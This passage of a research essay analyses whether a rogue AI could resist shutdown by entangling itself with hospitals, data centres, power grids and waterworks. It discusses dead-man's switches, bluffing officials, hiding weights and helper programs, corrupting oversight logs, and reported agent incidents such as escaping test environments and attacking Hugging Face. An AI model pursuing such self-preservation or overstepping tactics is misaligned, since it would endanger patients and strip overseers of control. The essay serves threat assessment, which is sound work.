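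If officials could revoke some of the AI's accounts without disturbing the hospital, and so cut the weekly risk from 2% to 0.2%, waiting a week would mean 2,000 expected deaths instead of 20,000. It would then make sense to prepare before shutting the AI down. But the AI could raise the risk by using the week to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage the fallback, and it would have more reason to do so if it discovered that officials were preparing to shut it down.

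The rule weighs all deaths equally, including those that officials cause by ordering a shutdown. Real officials may not weigh them equally, and they may hesitate to order a shutdown even when the rule favors one.

### The AI needs the grid too

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on nuclear strategy shaped the modern theory of deterrence, treated a threat as a problem of commitment. The threatener has to convince the other side that it would carry out an act that may hurt them both. This would be hard for an AI that threatens to black out a country, because its own chips need electricity.

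Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. It might survive on fewer in a single region. Robots are on the list because transformers need repair and failed chips need replacing. Until robots can do that work, the AI depends on human crews, who need water, food and hospitals. If the AI carried out a threat to destroy all of these, it would destroy its own support.

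A smaller threat avoids the problem. An AI doesn't need a hospital's medication records or one town's pumps, so it could damage those and keep running. If it had copies elsewhere, it could also sacrifice the grid in one region. And an AI that expected to be shut down everywhere within the hour couldn't save itself by sparing the grid. The objection therefore works best against threats of total collapse from an AI that could otherwise keep running.

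An AI can shield itself with systems that it also depends on. If a data centre houses both an AI and a hospital's records, their shared need for power makes the power hard to cut. The AI doesn't have to convince anyone that it would hurt itself, since officials would cause the harm by shutting it down. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it. An entangled AI leaves officials with that last chance simply by continuing to run. A dead-man's switch, which would cause harm if the AI stopped running, creates the same situation artificially, provided that officials know about it.

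### Secrecy and disclosure

Entanglement that officials don't know about can't deter them from shutting the AI down, but it might still help the AI afterward. If restarting the AI would restore the service, officials would have to decide whether to do so with patients already dying, and they could feel more pressure to restart it than they would have felt to leave it running. This works only for harm that a restart can undo, so officials would gain nothing by restarting an AI whose dead-man's switch had wiped the records.

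Disclosure can also make a shutdown more likely, because an AI that announces it has made itself dangerous to remove gives officials a reason to remove it. In the invented example, officials might put the AI's weekly risk at 0.01% before it reveals its links to the hospitals. The disclosure gives them a reason to wait a week, since they now know that preparation would avert 5,700 deaths. But if it also convinces them that the weekly risk is above 0.57%, they should shut the AI down immediately, and the AI would have been safer saying nothing.

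This objection is strong against stolen passwords and planted switches, which have no innocent explanation, but much weaker against ordinary dependence. When a hospital or utility buys an AI service and comes to rely on it, everyone can know about the link without inferring hostility. The AI doesn't need to announce anything, because hospital managers will tell officials what a shutdown would do to their patients. An AI that wanted a shield would therefore do well to be useful and wait, and until something went wrong it would look just like a well-behaved system.

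### Promises that neither side can keep

Schelling pointed out that a deterrent threat needs an assurance as well. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. An AI that threatens hospitals to avoid being shut down has to convince officials both that the hospitals will be harmed if they try to shut it down and that it will leave the hospitals alone if they let it run.

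The second half is harder. Backing down would not change the aims that made the AI dangerous, and it would leave the AI free to make more copies of itself and gather more money and passwords. If officials expect the AI to use that freedom against them later, they gain little by backing down. In the strike scenario that Clymer and colleagues describe, developers who give in to the AI systems' demands still risk a catastrophe.

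Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a similar problem. A kidnapper wants to release his prisoner but fears being reported. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. The prisoner could hand over something compromising, so that breaking the promise would harm him. An AI could try the equivalent by giving officials a list of its copies and the passwords to its accounts. This would make its promise more believable but also make the AI easy to shut down.

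Officials can't convincingly promise to spare the AI either. In the example, a week's preparation cuts the deaths from a shutdown from 6,000 to 300. At a risk of 0.01% a week, leaving the AI running for just over three weeks would cause more expected deaths than that, so officials would have good reason to break their promise. A capable AI could work this out on the first day, which would give it a motive to strike or to wreck the preparations before the week was over. Visibly building a fallback during a crisis may therefore raise the risk that officials face while they wait. A fallback built before the crisis would not give the AI this deadline.

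It is also unclear what officials could threaten in return. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary who weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a powerful rogue AI may not do this. Sanctions and legal liability may mean nothing to it. Officials have little to threaten it with beyond the shutdown they already intend, while the AI can threaten patients, whom officials are bound to care about.

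Gruetzemacher is more hopeful. He argues that better-prepared infrastructure would help deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would be less sure of success. The AI would only need to be able to estimate its chances, not to fear punishment. He also expects leaders to be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. An AI that could foresee this would have less to gain from entangling itself.

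### How far a bluff could go

To deter a shutdown, an AI may only need to persuade officials that it might be entangled with life-critical systems. Suppose it claims to be entangled with the hospitals in the invented example, and officials think the claim has a probability q of being true. If the claim is false, a shutdown kills nobody. Waiting therefore averts an expected q × 5,700 deaths.

At a weekly risk of 0.01%, a week's delay leads to 100 expected deaths, so it is justified if the AI's claim has more than about a 1.8% chance of being true. At a risk of 0.2%, the claim would need to be at least 35% likely, and at 2%, even a claim known to be true would not justify the delay. Bluffing therefore works best for an AI that officials don't consider very dangerous. But claiming to hold hospitals hostage is likely to make the AI seem more dangerous, which would weaken the bluff.

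Officials can use the week to check the claim as well as to prepare. Hospitals can report what their systems depend on, and technicians can look for the supposed links. If they find nothing, q falls and the reason to wait weakens. An AI could easily make a new claim about other hospitals, but officials who had caught it in one lie would have less reason to believe the next.

Checking is harder if officials have to rely on evidence that the AI can alter. Perez warns that a system may corrupt the records people need to decide whether to stop it, and cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it. A log showing that the AI controls a ventilator network would prove little if the AI could edit the log. But a nurse who sees that a ventilator runs with its network cable unplugged has evidence that the AI can't forge.

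## Sharing machines, buildings and power with essential services

If an AI claims to be running on a hospital's own servers, technicians can first check whether those servers are big enough to run it. A hospital's servers are almost certainly too small for the strongest models. An AI is more likely to share a commercial data centre or power lines with the computers that store the hospital's records.

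### Would a leading model fit in a hospital?

In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of AI agents working at a command line, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Moonshot AI made the model by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to its technical summary, *Kimi K3*.

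Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, describes the hardware needed to run a model of this size. The weights fill 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the next token may need different ones, so the chips' memory has to hold them all. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory, at 2,304 gigabytes, and AMD says its eight-chip server can hold the model too. Eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short. The still older H100 requires 32 chips in four servers. One such cluster produced 5.8 tokens a second for a single user, roughly a person's reading speed.

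Hospitals and water companies mostly buy computers to run databases, image archives and control software, which need little of this specialised memory. Few would need even one eight-chip AI server, although a teaching hospital that does its own AI research might. Ordinary graphics cards would be little help to an AI. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold the weights.

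An AI could get round the memory limit by keeping its weights on an ordinary server's disk and reading them in as needed, but it would run slowly. The 104 billion weights used for each token take up about 52 gigabytes at four bits each. A fast disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need more than seven seconds per token, or about two hours for 750 words. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory might manage a few tokens a second, but the AI would be using most of the machine, and staff would probably notice that the hospital's own software had become very slow.

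The AI could also split itself among machines in many hospitals, so that officials would have to disturb every hospital to remove all of it. But splitting a model makes it fragile. Spheron warns that each chip in such a group holds a different part of the model, so losing any one chip stops the whole group. Unless the AI kept spare copies of every part, officials could halt it by unplugging one machine, at whichever hospital needed its machine least. The parts would also have to exchange data for every token over the internet, which is far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

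A smaller model is more practical. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. If the gap has stayed about the same, a good graphics workstation in a radiology department could now run something close to the leading models of early 2026. Such a model is capable enough to be a serious nuisance, but the workstation would give it little protection, because technicians could disconnect it and the radiologists could read their scans on another.

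### Stored weights and helper programs

Storing a large model is much easier than running it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in about three and a half hours. A hospital that archives thousands of scans might not notice the extra traffic.

But an AI built on a public model has little reason to hide its weights in a hospital, because it can download them again. It would have more reason to hide whatever is unique to it, such as its memory files, stolen passwords and any changes that further training had made to its weights. These could take up far less space than the full weights. An AI running on a stolen copy of an unpublished model would have more reason to hide the full weights, since the copy in the hospital might be one of very few.

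Helper programs can be even smaller. One like the npm worm's checking program could run on a hospital server and wait for instructions, fetch a new copy of the AI after a shutdown, or act as a dead-man's switch.

Any harm to patients from removing such files would come from the search. If technicians know that one of a hospital's 200 servers holds a helper but can't tell which, they may have to take each one offline and rebuild it from a clean backup. They can do this in turn, starting with the servers the wards can most easily spare. Officials don't have to wait for them to finish before shutting down the AI's running copies elsewhere, unless a dead-man's switch is suspected. So hidden files could make an AI hard to eradicate without giving officials much reason to leave it running.

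### Tenants of the same data centre

For an AI with money, renting a server is easier than finding room on a hospital's computers. On 12 November 2026, Spheron listed an eight-chip B300 server at $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day, on terms that let the provider take the machine back without notice. In Spheron's test, the server produced 2,073 tokens a second running Kimi K3.1 Pro while handling 64 requests at once. One rented machine could therefore support dozens of AI agents at once.

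Amazon Web Services divides each cloud region into availability zones, which *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes as clusters of one or more data centres. Customers typically choose a region or zone and let the provider choose the building, so a hospital's systems and a rogue AI could end up in the same building by chance.

If the cloud provider knows which account the AI is using, the cleanest way to remove the AI is to suspend that account. If the provider knows only which server the AI is running on, it can stop that server. An ordinary cloud server often runs programs for several customers, so a hospital's database could be on the same one, and the provider would want to move the database to another machine first. A large model is less likely to share a server with other customers' programs, because it fills the memory of an entire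 AI server.

A hall is a room whose servers share power and cooling equipment. AI servers use much more electricity than ordinary ones and need stronger cooling, which gives operators a reason to put them in separate halls. Where they have done so, the provider could shut down every AI hall in a region and keep the hospital's records online. The hospital would still lose any AI services that run in those halls, such as a program that turns doctors' dictation into notes, but it could probably manage without dictation for much longer than without its medication records.

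Closing the whole site is the least selective option because it also stops the ordinary servers, storage and network equipment. Officials would need it mainly if the AI had broken into the provider's own controls. How well a shared building shields the AI therefore depends more on whether the provider can still tell its customers apart than on who those customers are.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

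At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply at three AWS sites in the Gulf. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. Two availability zones in the Emirates lost power, and 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services in the region were down at first.

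*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software among the services the strikes disrupted. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies also relied on the affected facilities. AWS warned customers that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again three weeks later. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that AWS was helping affected customers move to its servers elsewhere in the world.

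These events confirm that damage to a few buildings can interrupt many unrelated civilian services at once. They are weaker evidence that such damage causes deaths. Most people can do without ride sharing or food delivery for a few days, and a payment failure becomes dangerous gradually, as people run out of cash for food and medicine. A region whose hospitals kept their records in the damaged buildings could fare much worse.

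An orderly official shutdown of the same sites would also do less harm than the drone strikes that caused the Gulf outages. Officials can warn customers, let them copy their data first, and restore the power if the outage is worse than expected. Repairing a burnt-out data hall takes much longer.

The strikes hit both AI and civilian customers of the same company. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected it. Moving customers to other regions can keep an AI running just as it can a bank's services. If a provider emptied a region this way before closing it, a rogue AI renting machines under a false name could leave with everyone else. The provider would have to check who was moving, and it could give priority to customers it already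 knew, such as hospitals.

### When a data centre leaves the grid

Data centres and hospitals also share the power grid. Generation has to match demand at every moment. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce too much power, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (50 in much of the world). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough swings can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

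The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US grid, describes such an event in its *Incident Review*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line in an area of Virginia crowded with data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The short circuits made the voltage dip six times within 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

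Data centres have batteries to carry them through dips like these, and many would have returned to grid power almost at once. But some had a control that counts dips and typically switches the building to backup power after three within a minute. Someone must then reconnect the building by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. The loss was large because so many sites reacted together. *Data Center Event*, by NERC's engineer Bauer (2025), counts about 60 separate connection points, which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each.

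The grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that normally supports voltage. NERC considered neither figure dangerous, but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

On 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand disconnected without warning. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, called it the largest such event in its history. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of demand to disconnect. Demand across PJM's whole area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Operators turned down power plants and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes,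 while NERC's standards allow 30. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

In these events, the data centres left the grid and switched to backup power so that their computers would keep running. An AI in one of those buildings would probably have carried on without interruption. Officials who cut the public supply to stop an AI could therefore disturb the grid and leave the AI running.

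Stopping the computers first disturbs the grid less. If the site's staff reduce its load in steps, the grid company can turn down power plants at the same rate. In July 2026 PJM's operators had no notice and needed only nine minutes, so a planned closure of one large site should need little more than a conversation with the control room and perhaps a few hours of preparation. The electrical link therefore shields a rogue AI from shutdown less than, say, a hospital's need for its records does.

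The link would matter more on a small grid. A loss of 1,500 megawatts is about 1.5% of the demand PJM was serving that morning in 2026, and PJM belongs to a much larger network that helps absorb the shock. On an island with 6,000 megawatts of demand, the same loss would be a quarter of the total. The link would also matter more if officials wanted to close every data centre in a region at once, so that the AI couldn't move between them. They would then have to choose between surprising the AI and warning the grid company, unless they could reach the company's control room through a channel the AI couldn't read.

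Turning the sites back on also needs care. NERC points out that demand returning too quickly can unbalance the grid, just as losing it can, and recommends that grid companies agree in advance with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

An AI that controlled the backup systems of many data centres could deliberately cause a sudden loss, perhaps on a day when the grid was already short of reserves. That would be a threat, but it would shield the AI from shutdown only if the AI had also set up a dead-man's switch to cause the same loss once it was shut down.

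### New rules for large computing sites

Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). The order requires NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing sites by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. It also told NERC to write criteria for registering the companies that run such sites, which until then had not been subject to NERC's standards.

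The proposed standards passed their final ballot at NERC in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100,000 volts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

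PJM said in August that the first set of national standards would not address the cause of the Virginia events, which is that data centres disconnect during brief dips they could have ridden through. It expects NERC to cover that in 2027. PJM's own September draft (PJM, 2026) would require large computing sites to stay connected. One group of sites, including some already in operation, would have until November 2027 or a year after they start commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM could shorten this to 90 days for a site that was endangering the grid. Texas is further along. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the first facilities built to the state's new standard are about to come online. Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market, and argues that firm rules needn't slow its growth.

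None of these rules concerns rogue AI, but they could make a shutdown easier. Registration would show authorities who runs each large site, and agreed reconnection rates would help them bring sites back safely. But the 50-megawatt threshold is far too high for registration to reveal an individual AI. An eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro draws about 15 kilowatts, so a site could hold some 3,000 of them without reaching the threshold. Stopping one such server would make no difference to the grid. Sharing the grid protects an AI only when officials can't find the machines it runs on and have to close whole sites.

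Some data centres also sell their waste heat to networks that warm nearby buildings. Closing one of these data centres in winter could leave homes or a hospital cold if the network had no backup boilers. If it had them, the main cost would be fuel, and the heat already in the pipes and buildings would give the heating company some time to start the boilers.

### Moving AI away from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes placing AI infrastructure far from population centres because of the risk of conflict between states. It argues that a country making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres, and that this prospect could deter such bids much as nuclear arsenals deter nuclear war. It lists remote siting among the measures that would keep this arrangement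 stable, along with clear steps of escalation and more openness about what goes on in data centres.

Distance would reduce the physical danger, because fewer people would be living nearby if officials had to cut power by force or a rival state bombed the site. A remote site is also less likely to supply heat to homes.

Remote siting does much less for the other links. A hospital that uses an AI model over the internet depends on it just as much if the model runs in a desert a thousand kilometres away. If the remote site also rents ordinary servers to hospitals, shutting it down would cut off their records too. To prevent that, the operator would have to keep the systems of hospitals and other essential services out of the building, which it could also do in the middle of a city. This would be easiest at sites that only train new models, since they don't need to be close to users. Sites that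 answer users' requests have more reason to be near them. In any case, an AI with stolen credentials could rent space in an ordinary cloud region.

A remote site may still draw power from the same transmission network as the city. If it does, suddenly disconnecting it disturbs that network, and a line that serves little else may be less able to absorb the change. If the site had its own power plant and no connection to the public grid, officials could shut it down without affecting anyone else's electricity. However, they couldn't cut its power through the grid, so they would have to reach the plant or stop its fuel.

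## What it would take for an AI to control a grid, waterworks or hospital

An AI can end up in the same data centre as a hospital's records by renting a server there. Taking control of a waterworks or a power station is much harder, and the difficulty depends on whether the AI wants to gain access to its systems, break something or operate the plant.

### Access, disruption and control

An AI has access to a service if it can read data from the service's computers or send commands to them. It disrupts the service if it makes the service fail or run badly, even once. It has lasting control if it decides what the equipment does from day to day and the staff can't quickly take over.

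An AI with a stolen control-room password has access to the water tower's pump. If it stops the pump and the taps run dry that evening, it has disrupted the supply. For lasting control, it would have to keep water flowing on its own terms for weeks, through burst pipes and hot weather, while the water company tried to take back the pump. The company might succeed within an hour by sending an engineer with a key to the cabinet.

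An AI that has access to a plant and can disrupt its supply can threaten the town, but this doesn't protect the AI from shutdown. Lasting control can protect it, but only if the plant has come to need the AI's commands and nobody else can give them.

A dead-man's switch takes less skill than lasting control, because the AI only has to know one way to make the plant fail. But the switch must stay in place and working until the shutdown, which could be months away. A technician who replaces a controller or reloads its program might remove the switch without knowing it was there.

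### Why it is easier to stop a plant than to run one

Two waterworks can buy the same controller and use it for different jobs, so a command that opens a valve in one town might start a mixer in the next. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attackers lack this knowledge of the machinery. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. In one, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a programming error, and the code meant to tamper with the water was unfinished.

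The intruder at the food plant needed to know only one condition that would destroy the compressors. Someone running the plant would have to know every condition to avoid, and how to recover when a sensor failed or a part wore out.

The longer an AI controls a system, the more time its operators have to notice. In a made-up example, suppose they have a 5% chance each day of spotting an AI that is interfering with their equipment. The AI would have less than a 5% chance of going unnoticed for sixty days. If it only waited, and the daily chance of discovery were 0.1%, it would have about a 69% chance of staying hidden for a year. Under these assumptions, an AI could keep its access for a long time but would probably lose that access soon after starting to use it.

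An AI could lower the daily chance of discovery by falsifying what operators see. According to Help Net Security, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. In some cases the group changed the data on operators' screens. However, a water company also hears from customers whose taps have run dry, and its staff can read a gauge at the tower.

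Safety systems make lasting control harder, but they can make an outage easier to cause. If an AI pushes a boiler past its pressure limit, the safety system shuts the boiler down, and the AI can't restart it until the system's restart conditions are met. That shutdown might be enough for an AI that wanted only an outage.

Staff can also regain control of equipment by operating it by hand, as Ukrainian crews did after hackers cut the power in 2015. Where this is possible, an AI would have to keep people away from the equipment as well as control the computers.

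A hospital has no single set of controls for an AI to seize. Ventilators and infusion pumps can work on their own, and nurses and pharmacists can question a strange dose. An AI could realistically control at most the records, the medication orders and perhaps the building's ventilation and doors. It could do great harm by corrupting or locking these, but it would need hundreds of people to cooperate to keep a whole hospital running according to its plan.

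### Triton and Volt Typhoon

In 2017, human intruders infected the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware known as Triton. The US Justice Department later charged a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry over the attack. According to the indictment, unsealed in March 2022, the conspirators designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

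Triton therefore shows that attackers can sometimes reach safety systems. It also shows how easily even a well-resourced team can trip a plant by accident. The shutdowns prompted the investigation that exposed the malware. An AI trying to control a plant covertly would face the same problem, since its first mistake might stop the machinery and reveal the intrusion.

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies reported that the group had broken into the office networks of several American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to move into operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

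These intrusions show that an attacker can stay hidden for years, at least in office networks. Volt Typhoon was mostly waiting, though, so the intrusions are not evidence that anyone could operate the equipment for that long. For a rogue AI, the closest parallel is hidden access that it could later use to plant a dead-man's switch or carry out a threat.

Recent sabotage attempts have had mixed results. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) devotes a section to a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector, which hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and that the heat stayed on. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, pro-Russian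 hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025.

This public record may understate or overstate the threat. Companies don't disclose every attack, and intruders who are still waiting won't appear in it. But security companies have a commercial reason to make each discovery sound alarming.

### An AI finds the waterworks

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and used commercial AI models for much of the work. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them attack programs written by AI.

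The attacker asked Anthropic's Claude to explore the utility's office network. Within hours, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial systems and flagged it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no real knowledge of industrial systems and no earlier plan to attack them. Claude then tried to break into the server for the attacker but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems.

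This incident only partly weakens the knowledge barrier. Claude recognised what the server was for, which the attacker apparently could not have done alone, but nobody learned whether Claude could have operated the pumps. Dragos concluded that current models brought no new industrial capabilities and mainly added speed, and said its investigations had not found autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure. Those findings date from the spring of 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models.

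A person also chose the victim and gave the orders. The intrusion is evidence about what an AI can do for an attacker, but we can learn little from it about whether an AI would start such an attack for its own reasons.

### Tests on simulated plants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with the kinds of security weaknesses found in real ones. One, called Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The model starts at a given point inside the network and must exploit a series of linked weaknesses to reach an assigned objective.

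AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos got stuck in Cooling Tower on the office computers that lead to the control system. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how they would have handled the industrial part.

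Two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, did worse than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, and neither finished it. Anthropic published AISI's results for Opus 5 in July 2026. Opus 5 completed the corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts, but its best attempts at Cooling Tower reached three of the five flags that mark progress. AISI said it could draw no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology by itself.

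Small samples may explain part of this uneven record. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more.

The test is also easier than a real attack because the simulated networks are small and no defenders respond to the alarms the system records. AISI has a harder corporate range, with antivirus software on every machine and several other basic defences. By July no model had completed it. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23.

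Completing Cooling Tower also shows, at most, that a model can disrupt a plant. The model succeeds once it reaches the required end state, and doesn't have to keep the plant running afterwards while engineers try to regain control. A test of lasting control would need to cover days of simulated operation, with equipment failures, changing demand and staff who can drive to the site.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an experiment with a more realistic model of a water treatment plant. In the summer of 2025, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 re-create attacks on the model plant so that defenders could study them. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude found another way to do the same job. But the researchers had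 built those tools in advance and chosen which attacks to reproduce, so the experiment measured how much AI speeds up experts.

Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on an industrial controller so it would work on another device. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they succeeded in a test environment but still saw significant hurdles to repeating the attack without human guidance.

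AI models have since become better at hacking in general. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) agreed that the model could endanger real systems, but found that the model failed against fully hardened targets.

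Many small utilities are far from fully secured. In the Iran-linked campaign against American controllers, for example, the devices were openly reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not rely on any unknown flaw. An AI much weaker than Astra might therefore get into some waterworks, though even a far stronger one could struggle at a nuclear plant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest evidence that AI agents can break into outside infrastructure without orders is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Before the attack, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up, and they got out to the open internet. Perez notes that OpenAI at first described a single system straying from its task, but later investigations replaced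 that account.

Other laboratories found smaller incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three in which Claude had compromised real infrastructure. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that several cases had come close to causing harm.

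None of these agents is known to have attacked a physical plant. Hugging Face's computers are much like the ones on which developers train and test AI agents. The agents didn't need to understand a pump, get past an independent safety system or keep Hugging Face's service running. The attack shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate, leave a test environment and compromise a company that nobody told them to attack. It is still unknown whether they could do the same to a power station or keep control of it afterwards.

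Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. If agents attacked a grid company in the same way, officials might know the grid was in danger long before they knew which AI to shut down.

### Control that people hand over

An AI that a company has put in charge of its equipment avoids most of the obstacles that an intruder faces. Engineers explain the machinery to it and connect it to the right controls, and operators treat its commands as normal. Over the years, staff may also get out of practice at running the equipment by hand. The independent safety system is then the only obstacle to lasting control that remains fully intact, unless someone has connected the AI to that too.

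Companies already let AI operate some machinery. In 2022, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa adjusted the valves of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant by itself for 35 days, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses, and that a new AI model would coordinate their movements and cut their travel time by 10%. Each of these systems does one job, and neither is a general-purpose agent that might form plans of its own.

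Hospitals use AI widely, but mostly for advice. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US had predictive AI linked to their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to government figures published in 2025. Such a program might warn that a patient is likely to deteriorate, and a doctor or nurse then decides what to do. If the program were shut down, staff would lose its warnings, but ventilators and medication orders would continue as before.

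Comparable figures for grid control rooms and water treatment plants are scarce. Grid companies have long used software that adjusts power plants' output every few seconds, but it follows fixed formulas, so it shouldn't count as a step towards handing control to a frontier model.

Official figures could also miss a lot of AI use. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records, for example to troubleshoot equipment, write code or support operating decisions. An engineer who copies code written by a model into a controller gives the model some influence over the plant, even if the company has no contract with the model's developer. But the model has no continuing control, because the engineer can replace the code.

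Thapa and colleagues write that infrastructure companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. They recommend limiting what each AI can access, requiring human approval for its actions and keeping a way to reverse them. A scheduling model under these limits could still become hard to replace, but it would have much less power to keep engineers out.

An AI therefore seems more likely to gain lasting control through delegation than through intrusion, which seems more plausible as a way to cause disruption. But delegation helps a rogue AI only if the AI in charge goes rogue or a rogue AI can take over its position. A company that relied on a well-behaved narrow program would depend on AI without giving a rogue one any control.

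### Whether more capable AI would overcome the obstacles

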